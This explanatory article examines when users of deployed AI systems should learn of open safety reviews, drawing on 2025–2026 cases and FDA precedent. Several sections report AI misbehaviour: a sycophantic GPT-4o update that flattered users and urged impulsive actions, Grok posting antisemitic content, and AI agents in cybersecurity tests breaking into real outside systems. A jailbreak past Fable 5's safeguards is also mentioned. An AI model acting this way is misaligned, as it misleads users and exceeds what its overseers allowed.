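# Telling users when a deployed AI system is under safety review

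## What a safety review of a deployed AI system is, and who depends on the system

A safety review of a deployed AI system is an open inquiry into whether a system that people already use is unsafe. Developers test models before release, but the tests miss some hazards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes two ways these can emerge later. Some hazards appear only when a model interacts with other software, or with people who want to misuse it, in combinations that no test reproduced. Others arise because users get more out of a released model than its developer did, for instance by giving it tools or letting it prompt itself in a loop. A developer may then have to investigate a product that customers already rely on in their daily work. Whether and when to tell those customers depends a good deal on who they are and how the model reaches them.

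### How a hosted model reaches people

Most of the leading models are hosted. They run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. Nobody else needs a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a different matter, since no developer can call the copies back. O'Brien and colleagues leave them out of their framework for that reason.)

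A hosted model reaches the public by three main routes. People use the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses connect their software to the model through a programming interface, or API, and build its answers into their own products. Cloud platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models to companies, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, citing a confidential share prospectus that Reuters had obtained.

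In a hypothetical case, a small software company sells clinics a scheduling tool that reads patients' messages and books appointments. The tool passes each message to a hosted model, which the software company buys through a cloud platform. The patient deals with the clinic, the clinic with the software company, the software company with the platform, and the platform with the developer. The software company is a dependent business, meaning that its product runs on another company's model. The clinic is also a dependent business, but indirectly, through the software company. The developer may not know that the clinic exists. O'Brien and colleagues make the general point that users of downstream applications are harder to identify than paying customers.

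### Aliases, snapshots and deprecation

The software company has to name a model in each request. It can name a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, which is a label that the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI pointed the alias "chat-latest" at a different snapshot on 24 November 2026, and it promises in its *Changelog* to update the snapshot behind the alias regularly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found from the release notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the company kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the system behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic has advised customers to use aliases only for experiments and snapshots in working products.

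A snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind a given model name, but reserves the right to change what surrounds them, including the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the router that directs each request. It advises customers who notice odd behaviour from a stable model to suspect such a change. Abraham and Bucknall call the change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. Of the nine developers whose public documents they scored, two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the seven that also ran a chat app disclosed which snapshot the app was using. A review could therefore begin and end with a stricter filter in place, and the clinic would know only that the tool had become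 slightly more restrictive.

Because every request goes through machines that the provider controls, the provider can also remove a model for everyone at once. It usually announces the retirement date in advance, a process called deprecation. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days for the rest, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

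These notice periods give customers time to test a replacement and switch to it. But OpenAI offers them "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and AWS applies the same exception to at least one OpenAI model it resells, GPT-6.1 Sol. So the promise of notice is weakest when a safety review has gone badly.

Retirement notices also give some idea of how well companies pass a message down the chain when they have plenty of time. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using the model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates that apply to them. Those dates can differ a lot from Anthropic's own. Abraham and Bucknall found that AWS listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its API. Some businesses pass the message on to their customers. Make, which sells tools for automating work, warned in *Anthropic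 Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using either of two retiring Claude models would fail after that date, and listed replacements. In the clinic's case, someone at the software company would have to warn the clinic.

### The stages of a review

A review has five stages: signal, inquiry, finding, correction and closure. They overlap with the cycle of monitoring, execution and follow-up that O'Brien and colleagues adapted from computer security.

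A signal is a first indication of a possible problem, before anyone has confirmed it. It may come from automated monitoring, a repeat of the developer's own tests, an outside researcher, a news story or a complaint. For example, a receptionist at the clinic might report that the tool has given a patient with chest pain a routine appointment eleven days away.

During the inquiry, staff have to work out what the alert means. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish real incidents from false alarms and from "benign positives", where the alert correctly detected something harmless, such as an authorised security test. Staff rank the remaining cases by likely impact and escalate the serious ones. They may have reason to keep the inquiry quiet. If they suspect an attacker, defenders sometimes hold back a response so that the attacker does not realise they are watching.

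A finding is a conclusion by the developer or an authority about whether the problem is real. Here the developer might establish that the model treats messages as routine when patients play their symptoms down ("sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing"). If the problem is real, a correction follows. Closure then covers testing the repair, restoring service, and working out why nobody caught the fault earlier. This can take a while; in one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a developer lifts a cap on hourly requests only after several months of follow-up.

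The order is not strict. O'Brien and colleagues want response plans to include temporary measures that can be used during an investigation. They point to the COVID-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after a participant fell ill, although the treatment might not have been the cause. A pause like that reveals the review. If a developer switches off a model as a precaution, its customers will notice within minutes, and the developer can only choose how much to explain.

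Developers probably conduct most reviews from start to finish, since they have the logs and can alter the model. Outside evaluators, such as academic groups or testing organisations, can also investigate, but they see less and may need permission. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. An outside evaluator cannot fix the system itself, so its report remains a signal, though perhaps a very strong one, until the developer or an authority accepts it.

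A regulator can demand documents and impose measures before it has reached a conclusion. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT while its inquiry into privacy and the protection of children was still open, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. O'Brien and colleagues cite this block as an early example of a deployment correction. A government order can also leave little room for an inquiry. In June 2026, for example, The Next Web reported that a US order had led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers worldwide.

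### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine. The right-hand column applies each to the invented clinic.

| Correction | Examples | What the clinic might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may use the model | Blocking particular users; serving only an approved list | Nothing, or a complete loss of service if the software company is not on the list |
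| Limits on how much | Caps on requests, end users or applications | Bookings pile up at busy hours |
| Limits on what the model can do | Filtering outputs; shortening the text it can take into account; retraining to remove an ability | Some messages come back unprocessed, or the tool sorts them differently |
| Limits on what it may be used for | Banning high-stakes uses; cutting off access to other software | The tool may no longer handle medical messages, or can no longer write to the calendar |
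| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; deleting it; barring its return until an independent review approves | The tool stops working until the software company changes models |

The last row covers withdrawal, in which a developer removes a model from use by choice or under orders. It is the correction most likely to cause harm itself, because it breaks whatever customers have built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that few users depended on either by then. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that customers rely on more heavily. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a person, and writing the possibility of corrections into customers' contracts. The clinic could perhaps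 fall back on two receptionists taking calls, if someone has warned them.

### Four kinds of notice

The clinic could receive four different messages about the same fault, in roughly this order:

- A standing warning, which was in the terms of use from the start: "The model makes mistakes. Staff should check anything that affects a patient's care." It gives a general statement of risk and is tied to no particular review.
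- A review notice, sent while the inquiry is open and before any finding: "We are looking into a report that the model may misjudge how urgent a message is. We have not confirmed this."
- A finding notice, sent once the developer has established the problem: "The model treats some urgent messages as routine when patients play down their symptoms. Please recheck all bookings since 3 March."
- A withdrawal notice: "This model will stop answering at 18:00 on Friday. Switch to another model or book by hand."

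The review notice gives by far the least specific guidance on what to do, because nobody yet knows whether there is a fault. Unlike the other notices, it also obliges the sender to follow up. If the review finds nothing, there is no finding notice to send, but everyone who received the review notice will want to know that the review is over. A withdrawal notice need not give a reason, so a clinic that receives one without a finding notice might never learn that it has old bookings to recheck.

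O'Brien and colleagues imagine two incidents. In both, the developer tells customers only after deciding on a restriction, and separately contacts those whose work is critical to safety. Their framework does not address whether to tell ordinary users about a review.

### What each audience could do with a notice

A consumer using a chat app can stop asking it about the subject in doubt, check earlier answers or switch to another product. The clinic's patients have fewer options, since they may not know that a model reads their messages, and if they receive a notice they can do little more than call and ask to speak to a person.

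A business that depends on the system can do much more. The software company could route every message that mentions a symptom to a human, rerun last month's messages through a second model to see where the two disagree, or switch to another provider. How fast it can switch depends on its size and on whether it has prepared. Fortune (2026) reported that, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the US Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved two-thirds or more of its AI work away from the company and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The dispute was over terms and involved no safety review, but notice of a review might prompt a similar move. A five-person firm with one supplier would struggle to do the same.

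Regulators can use a notice to ask for records, find out whether rival models share the fault, and alert hospitals or power companies that depend on the model. They are also the only recipients who can order a correction.

Investors matter here because the law already gives them a claim to material information, meaning information important enough that a reasonable investor would want it before deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. News of a review could meet that test, although none of those decisions would make the patient safer. 龙 reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that most of its large customers have no long-term contract. A notice that frightened one of them might therefore noticeably reduce the company's revenue. Investors routinely get a standing warning in the form of risk factors, the statements in a securities filing of things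 that could make the investment lose value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, directs buyers to a section of them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they include the possibility that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### The question and four answers to it

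People disagree about whether users of a deployed AI system should be told about a safety review while it is still open, and if so, which users, when and in what words. Each of the four main positions has a precedent in a field that faced the problem before AI developers did.

- Tell users when the review opens, as American drug and vehicle regulators do with some of their inquiries, so that people can take precautions in the meantime.
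- Tell users only after a finding, in the spirit of American consumer product law, which gives manufacturers some protection against publicity about defects that nobody has established.
- Tell regulators and dependent businesses first, much as security researchers report a flaw to the software's maker before they publish it.
- Rely on standing warnings, as companies that sell shares do when they list their risk factors and say nothing of an individual inquiry unless the law requires it.

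## What users were told about reviews and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have not settled on any of these four answers. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, customers mostly learned of a problem when the developer changed or removed the product, or days later. In the clearest exception, the information came from a regulator.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report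 that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

At least five other companies also called senior officials with concerns on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts differ on when Anthropic learned how seriously the government took the matter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat. On either account, Anthropic, Amazon and several parts of the government knew of the concern for hours before the first known message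 to customers. Amazon, which resells Claude, had known since at least the day before.

The rest of Friday went as follows, in Eastern time:

- 5:21pm: Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, by the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it decided to disable the models for everyone.
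- 8:50pm: Anthropic posted a status notice headed "We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5". A copy survives in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026); IsDown is a service that collects outage reports.
- 9:01pm: Fable 5 was still working for the software developer Simon Willison.
- 9:26pm, if the copy uses universal time: AWS told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
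- 9:59pm: a script that Willison had set to greet the model about once a minute got an error instead of a reply. The log is in Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.
- 11:04pm: Notion, which makes workplace software, told its customers that it had disabled Fable 5, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

The status notice appeared when it was nearly two in the morning in London, 69 minutes before the cut-off that Willison logged. But it described the suspension as already done, so customers who read it had no way of knowing they had an hour left to save their work.

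The notice linked to Anthropic's statement, which announced the withdrawal and was also the first official word to customers that anyone was looking into Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that the government's letter gave no specifics, but said it believed the concern was a jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. These details are fairly useful to a customer deciding whether to recheck past work, although they came from one side of a dispute. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the order as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

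#### What happened to work in progress

The error Willison received read "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." and linked to Anthropic's statement. A person can act on that message within seconds, but a program not written to handle it stops. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter and secondary source, reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while API calls to Fable 5 returned errors. The State of AI, also a secondary source, reported that sessions already running began to fail too.

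The effect on users depended on whether the substitute was good enough. The reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had a software development workflow "stopped in its tracks" because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. The extra traffic may also have caused problems for the substitute. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03pm, four minutes after Willison's cut-off, but the same model had shown errors earlier that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

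Dependent businesses passed the message on, some of them quickly. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant had offered Fable 5 since its release, added a note to its three-day-old launch announcement. The note, dated 12 June and effective the same day, listed the Claude models that still worked. Notion moved customers' custom agents (automated assistants that customers had set up themselves) from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which kept the agents working but on a model the customers had not chosen. If the clinic's scheduling tool had run on Fable 5, a switch like this would have kept it scheduling appointments but changed, perhaps slightly, which messages it treated as urgent.

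*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends finding every direct and indirect connection to the suspended models, recording when access stopped and which substitute replaced them, and checking whether customer contracts or industry rules require new validation before a switch. Few companies could do all that in 69 minutes. With even a day's warning of a possible suspension, a company could at least have listed its connections.

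#### How the review ended

For the next two and a half weeks the review was public, because the models' absence had revealed it, but customers still got little help in planning around it. On 18 June an Anthropic director in Seoul said that the company was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days", according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) noted that the government's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary had confirmed the change.

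Anthropic then reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It had nevertheless trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic told customers that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, making the restored Fable 5 slightly more restrictive than before. It promised to notify users whenever the system blocked a request and passed it to Opus 4.8.

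Cosmic, a company that builds on Claude, warned customers in its notice *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any agents it had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back to Fable 5.

Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It did not promise in the same post to tell customers when an investigation is open.

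### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update more quickly and without government involvement. It began rolling out the update to ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this behaviour could raise safety concerns for people in poor mental health.

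Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

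On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day. The Decoder (2025) calls this a follow-up, so some people had presumably heard from Altman already. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and most of them probably did not follow him on X. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after removing the update, and a longer one on 2 May.

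An earlier notice could have helped here because it would have reached the people the fault affected. Someone who had asked ChatGPT over the weekend whether to quit a job or stop a treatment could have sought a second opinion. OpenAI did not suggest in either of its posts that users recheck advice they received between Thursday and the rollback, though it acknowledged in the longer one that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

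OpenAI conceded that it had communicated badly. It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes said too little about what had changed. It promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to list their known limitations. Those promises cover changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, but not periods like the two days when it suspected a fault and was still checking.

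### Grok, July 2025 and January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers people on the social network X. At about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind it and inadvertently restored old instructions. The bot then posted antisemitic and violent messages, some of them praising Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

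xAI's own account, quoted by Willison (2025), is that staff noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. They removed instructions one at a time to see which mattered, and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one telling the bot not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". xAI apologised and explained all this on Saturday 12 July, four days after it took the bot offline, as JNS also reports. A review notice on the Tuesday morning would have added little, since anyone on X could read what Grok was posting. The later explanation was more useful. xAI published the new system prompt too, which let outsiders check part of the repair.

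Six months later, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people and posting them on X. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, wrote to X on 5 January. X replied by the 9 January deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether the company had met its legal duties to protect people in the UK.

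That announcement is a real review notice. It named the company, the product and the suspected failure, and Ofcom published it on the day the formal investigation opened, before any finding. Three days later, X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this and added to the same page that the investigation would continue, so readers could see that X had made a correction and that nobody had yet confirmed it was enough. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom set out the next steps and the limits of its powers over AI chatbots.

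When someone asked for X's reply to Ofcom's first letter, Ofcom confirmed that the reply existed but declined to release it. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, told readers to expect even a provisional decision to take a few months, and noted that the UK Information Commissioner's Office had opened its own investigation. Many of the people at risk did not use Grok. A woman whose photograph someone else uploads to the chatbot has no account through which xAI could warn her, so a public announcement was probably the only notice that could reach her.

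### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests, July to September 2026

In the last episode, in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison had published an article about it by 22 July, so the intrusion was disclosed within three weeks. The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August.

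Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A customer who read the first disclosure would not have known about all four incidents until September.

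The organisations whose systems the models entered had the most urgent need to know, but customers of the same models also had some reason to know. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A business that learned this might want to restrict what a Claude agent can reach inside its network. A public post mainly reaches people who are already paying attention, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic also wrote to such customers separately.

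### The cases side by side

Grok has two rows here, because the two incidents had little in common besides the product.

| Case | When the problem was known | When a review began | Who heard, and when | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By 11 June 2026, to Amazon and US officials | 11–12 June | Customers, at 8:50pm on 12 June, 69 minutes before the logged cut-off | Switch to another model |
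| GPT-4o update | Testers had doubts before release; OpenAI was sure by 27 April 2025 | Monitoring over the weekend of 26–27 April | Altman's followers on X, by 29 April; readers of OpenAI's site, that week | Distrust flattering advice; get a second opinion |
| Grok's posts | Morning of 8 July 2025 | The same morning | Everyone on X, when the bot went offline that day; explanation on 12 July | Ignore or report the posts |
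| Grok's images | By early January 2026 | Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January | The public, on 12 January | Report images; be careful about posting photographs |
| Test intrusions | July 2026 for OpenAI; unclear for Anthropic | Unclear; METR published its investigation in August | The public, by 22 July for OpenAI and from 30 July to 9 September for Anthropic; separate notice to customers unclear | Restrict what their own agents can reach |

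The possible benefits of a review notice, listed in the last column, vary a lot. A notice could have protected GPT-4o's users from bad advice. For most users of Fable 5, the danger was that somebody else would misuse the model, so a notice would mainly have helped them keep their work running.

The time in which a notice could help users also varies. OpenAI went from suspicion to correction in a weekend, and xAI in less than a day. A rule requiring notice when a review opens would have given their users at most a day or two of warning, and only if the company had sent it almost immediately. Ofcom's investigation was always likely to take months, so an early announcement could be useful for much longer.

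The table is also limited to cases that became public, mostly because something visible happened. If a developer investigates a complaint, finds nothing and tells nobody, there is no public record of the review, so the table can't be used to estimate how common such reviews are.

### What providers routinely disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) scores nine developers that sell access to their models. Its 29 questions cover version names, change notes, retirement policies and whether published safety tests can be matched to the model customers actually get. The scores are based on more than 270 pieces of evidence, all from public documents and ordinary API access. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies separately, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would have agreed.

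The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. It rises to 45.0% after adjusting for two companies that have no comparable chat app and could score at most 35. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's score may partly reflect limited access, since its hosted service was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study.

The companies were much better at announcing new products than at describing changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine kept a public changelog, but only three or four used it to describe changes in how an existing model behaved (the paper gives four of nine in its text but 3/9 in the score beside it). Only the two mentioned earlier flagged changes relevant to safety.

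None of the scorecard's 29 questions covers whether a provider tells anyone that a safety review is open. The closest ones cover whether the changelog discloses safety-relevant changes and whether developers hear about changes when they occur, both of which concern the end of a review. The method would also miss a provider that privately emailed its business customers about an inquiry but did not publicly document the practice. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that public notice of corrections is patchy, but only indirect evidence about notice of reviews, although a company that does not announce corrections seems unlikely to disclose that it is investigating a possible problem.

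Abraham and Bucknall propose a remedy with the same focus, in which three kinds of change would require the provider to act. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a surrounding component would require disclosure within a fixed period. The disclosure rule would have covered the new classifier on Fable 5, but nothing in the scheme would have applied on the Thursday when Amazon was telling officials about the jailbreak.

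The study also shows that a reseller can retire a model much later than its developer does. Besides AWS's 143-day lag in retiring Claude 3 Haiku, it found a 338-day lag for a model from the Canadian company Cohere. In June, by contrast, within about four hours of the government's directive, AWS was telling customers that it was revoking Fable 5. Resellers can evidently act fast when the developer asks them to. But if a review found a fault in a model that the developer had already retired, a reseller might still be serving it, and the developer's customer list would not show who was using it.

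### Notice periods and their exceptions

Customers can count on much more warning before planned retirements. The promised notice periods described earlier range from two weeks to six months, depending on the provider and the model.

Businesses that buy from a reseller may get less notice. GitHub gave Copilot customers 35 days' notice of one set of retirements in January 2026, 36 days' notice in March for Claude Sonnet 4, and 32 days' notice in July for six more models. GitHub dropped Sonnet 4 on 6 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic's retirement date of 15 June, so a Copilot customer who had planned around Anthropic's date would have lost the model sooner than expected. Retirement plans can also change. Two days after the January batch was due to retire, GitHub edited the announcement to remove a Google model that it had decided to keep. In July it let individual subscribers on annual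 plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 after everyone else had lost it.

Still, each of these notices named a date and, usually, a replacement, and gave customers at least a month to test it. Fable 5's users got none of that time. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice arguably did not apply to them, because the company was suspending the model, not retiring it. OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance concerns sets no minimum notice, and it would cover both a developer's own safety finding and a government order like the one in June.

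## The view that users should be told when a review opens

Nobody appears to have argued publicly that AI developers should tell ordinary users whenever they open a safety review. Abraham and Bucknall come fairly close, but they want providers to disclose changes to a system rather than doubts about it. The case for early notice comes mostly from drug and vehicle regulators, who have practised it for years.

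### Why tell people before anyone is sure

The people who use a product bear its risks, and they differ in how much those risks matter to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this view in March 2007 in *Drug Safety Information*, its guidance on what it tells the public about medicines already on sale. The agency wrote that early information, sometimes published while it was still deciding whether to act, would help patients and doctors make better-informed choices about treatment.

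The same reasoning works for AI. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that the problem is real, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the burden of the precaution. The developer usually has the best estimate of the chance but knows much less about the harm and the burden. At the clinic with the scheduling tool, having a receptionist read every message that mentions a symptom might take an hour a day, and missing a heart attack could kill someone. A hairdresser who uses the same tool has no reason to do anything. If the developer stays silent until it is sure, it makes the same choice for the clinic and the hairdresser.

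Businesses that depend on a model also need time to prepare for losing it. A review notice would have given Fable 5's customers a reason to test a second model, although it would not have meant that they were certain to lose the first. Such a test is useful even if the review leads to no action.

Keeping a review quiet also gives an advantage to anyone who already knows about it. Amazon and the others who heard early about Fable 5 could have used the time to protect their own work, although there is no evidence that any of them did. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a record from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a better-documented example. On 27 June 2024 Tesla told the agency about a fatal crash the previous November in which its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was in use. The next day it began developing an update to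 the part of the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. Drivers learned that anyone was looking into the problem only when NHTSA opened its public investigation on 17 October, almost 16 weeks after Tesla's engineers started work on it.

News of a possible problem also tends to get out without an official notice. The FDA acknowledged in its guidance that people could already get most of the information it was posting by filing freedom of information requests. The first federal inquiry into how Waymo's robotaxis behave around school buses followed a video from Atlanta of one driving around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that cites TechCrunch. If people hear about a problem from a video, an official notice can at least add what investigators know and what they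 are still checking.

The FDA also hoped that doctors who knew about a possible problem would report more cases of it. An AI developer might want the same from its customers, since a clinic can spot wrong bookings that the developer would often miss.

### The FDA's rules for early notices

The FDA wrote its guidance after several years of public concern about widely used medicines, including antidepressants and anti-inflammatory drugs. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) reports that regulators, drug companies and the health system had begun to grapple with when to tell patients about a risk. The FDA's first plan, in 2005, was a web page called Drug Watch. It later dropped the name, which people might have confused with its MedWatch programme, but kept the idea of publishing unresolved concerns.

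The guidance covers what the FDA calls emerging drug safety information, which nobody has fully analysed or confirmed but which might change the balance of a drug's benefits and risks enough to affect decisions about taking it. Although the FDA is the agency best known for early notices, it does not promise to publish all of this information, and it does not issue a notice every time it opens a review. It considers how reliable the data are, how large and serious the risk is compared with the disease, whether the drug could plausibly be the cause, how many people take it, and whether patients could do anything to reduce the risk. It also considers the effect on medical practice and on groups such as children.

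The guidance also has rules to limit the damage if the concern turns out to be wrong:

- The FDA aims to warn the manufacturer at least 24 hours before the first notice. It may ask the company to check facts, but the judgement is its own.
- A rival that advertises its drug as safer because of an early notice may be making a false or misleading claim. The same goes for a company that plays a notice down.
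- If the evidence clears the drug, the FDA plans to publish an update "of comparable prominence".

No equivalent of the second rule exists specifically for AI. If a developer announced that it was reviewing a model, a competitor could quote the announcement to customers the same day, subject only to ordinary advertising law.

### Tiotropium, 2008 to 2010

Between 2007 and 2010, the FDA published some of these notices under the title "Early Communication about an Ongoing Safety Review". One concerned tiotropium (Spiriva HandiHaler), Boehringer Ingelheim's inhaled drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

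Tiotropium's manufacturer had pooled 29 trials with about 13,500 patients and found a possible extra risk of stroke. The FDA's *Early Communication about an Ongoing Safety Review of Tiotropium*, dated 18 March 2008, reported about 8 strokes a year for every 1,000 patients on the drug, against 6 on a placebo. The FDA began the notice by stating that posting the information did not mean it "has concluded there is a causal relationship" or was advising doctors to stop prescribing the drug. It had not decided whether to take any action, and it would update the page when it knew more. It added that it had not confirmed the company's analysis and that patients should not stop taking the drug before talking to their doctor.

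These numbers are specific enough to help patients decide. A patient who had already had a stroke might reasonably ask about alternatives, while another might accept two extra cases in a thousand to be able to breathe.

The FDA expected results from UPLIFT, a four-year trial of tiotropium with about 6,000 patients, in June 2008. On 7 October it reported that preliminary results showed no extra risk of stroke, but it kept the review open. By then, two outside studies had between them linked tiotropium or similar drugs to more deaths, heart attacks or strokes. One pooled 17 trials with 14,783 patients, and the other compared 32,130 patients with ten times as many controls.

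This is probably the best evidence for early notice. The two studies would have appeared in medical journals whatever the FDA did. Because its review was already public, the agency could put the reassuring trial result beside them on a page that doctors had reason to check.

The FDA closed the review on 14 January 2010. Its *Follow-Up to the October 2008 Updated Early Communication* (2010) reported how often each event happened on the drug relative to placebo, where 1 means no difference. The figure was 0.95 for stroke (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.29), 0.73 for heart attack (0.53 to 1.00) and 0.73 for death from cardiovascular causes (0.56 to 0.96), so cardiovascular deaths were, if anything, rarer among patients on the drug. A committee of outside advisers had already voted that the trial resolved the concerns. The FDA told doctors to keep prescribing the drug and issued a press release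 the same day. FDA staff explained the reasoning again that September in Michele, Pinheiro and Iyasu's *The Safety of Tiotropium* (2010), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The FDA kept its promise to report back, but took nearly 22 months to do so. During that time, patients had official notice of a possible risk that the large trial did not confirm.

### Lists, symbols and device alerts

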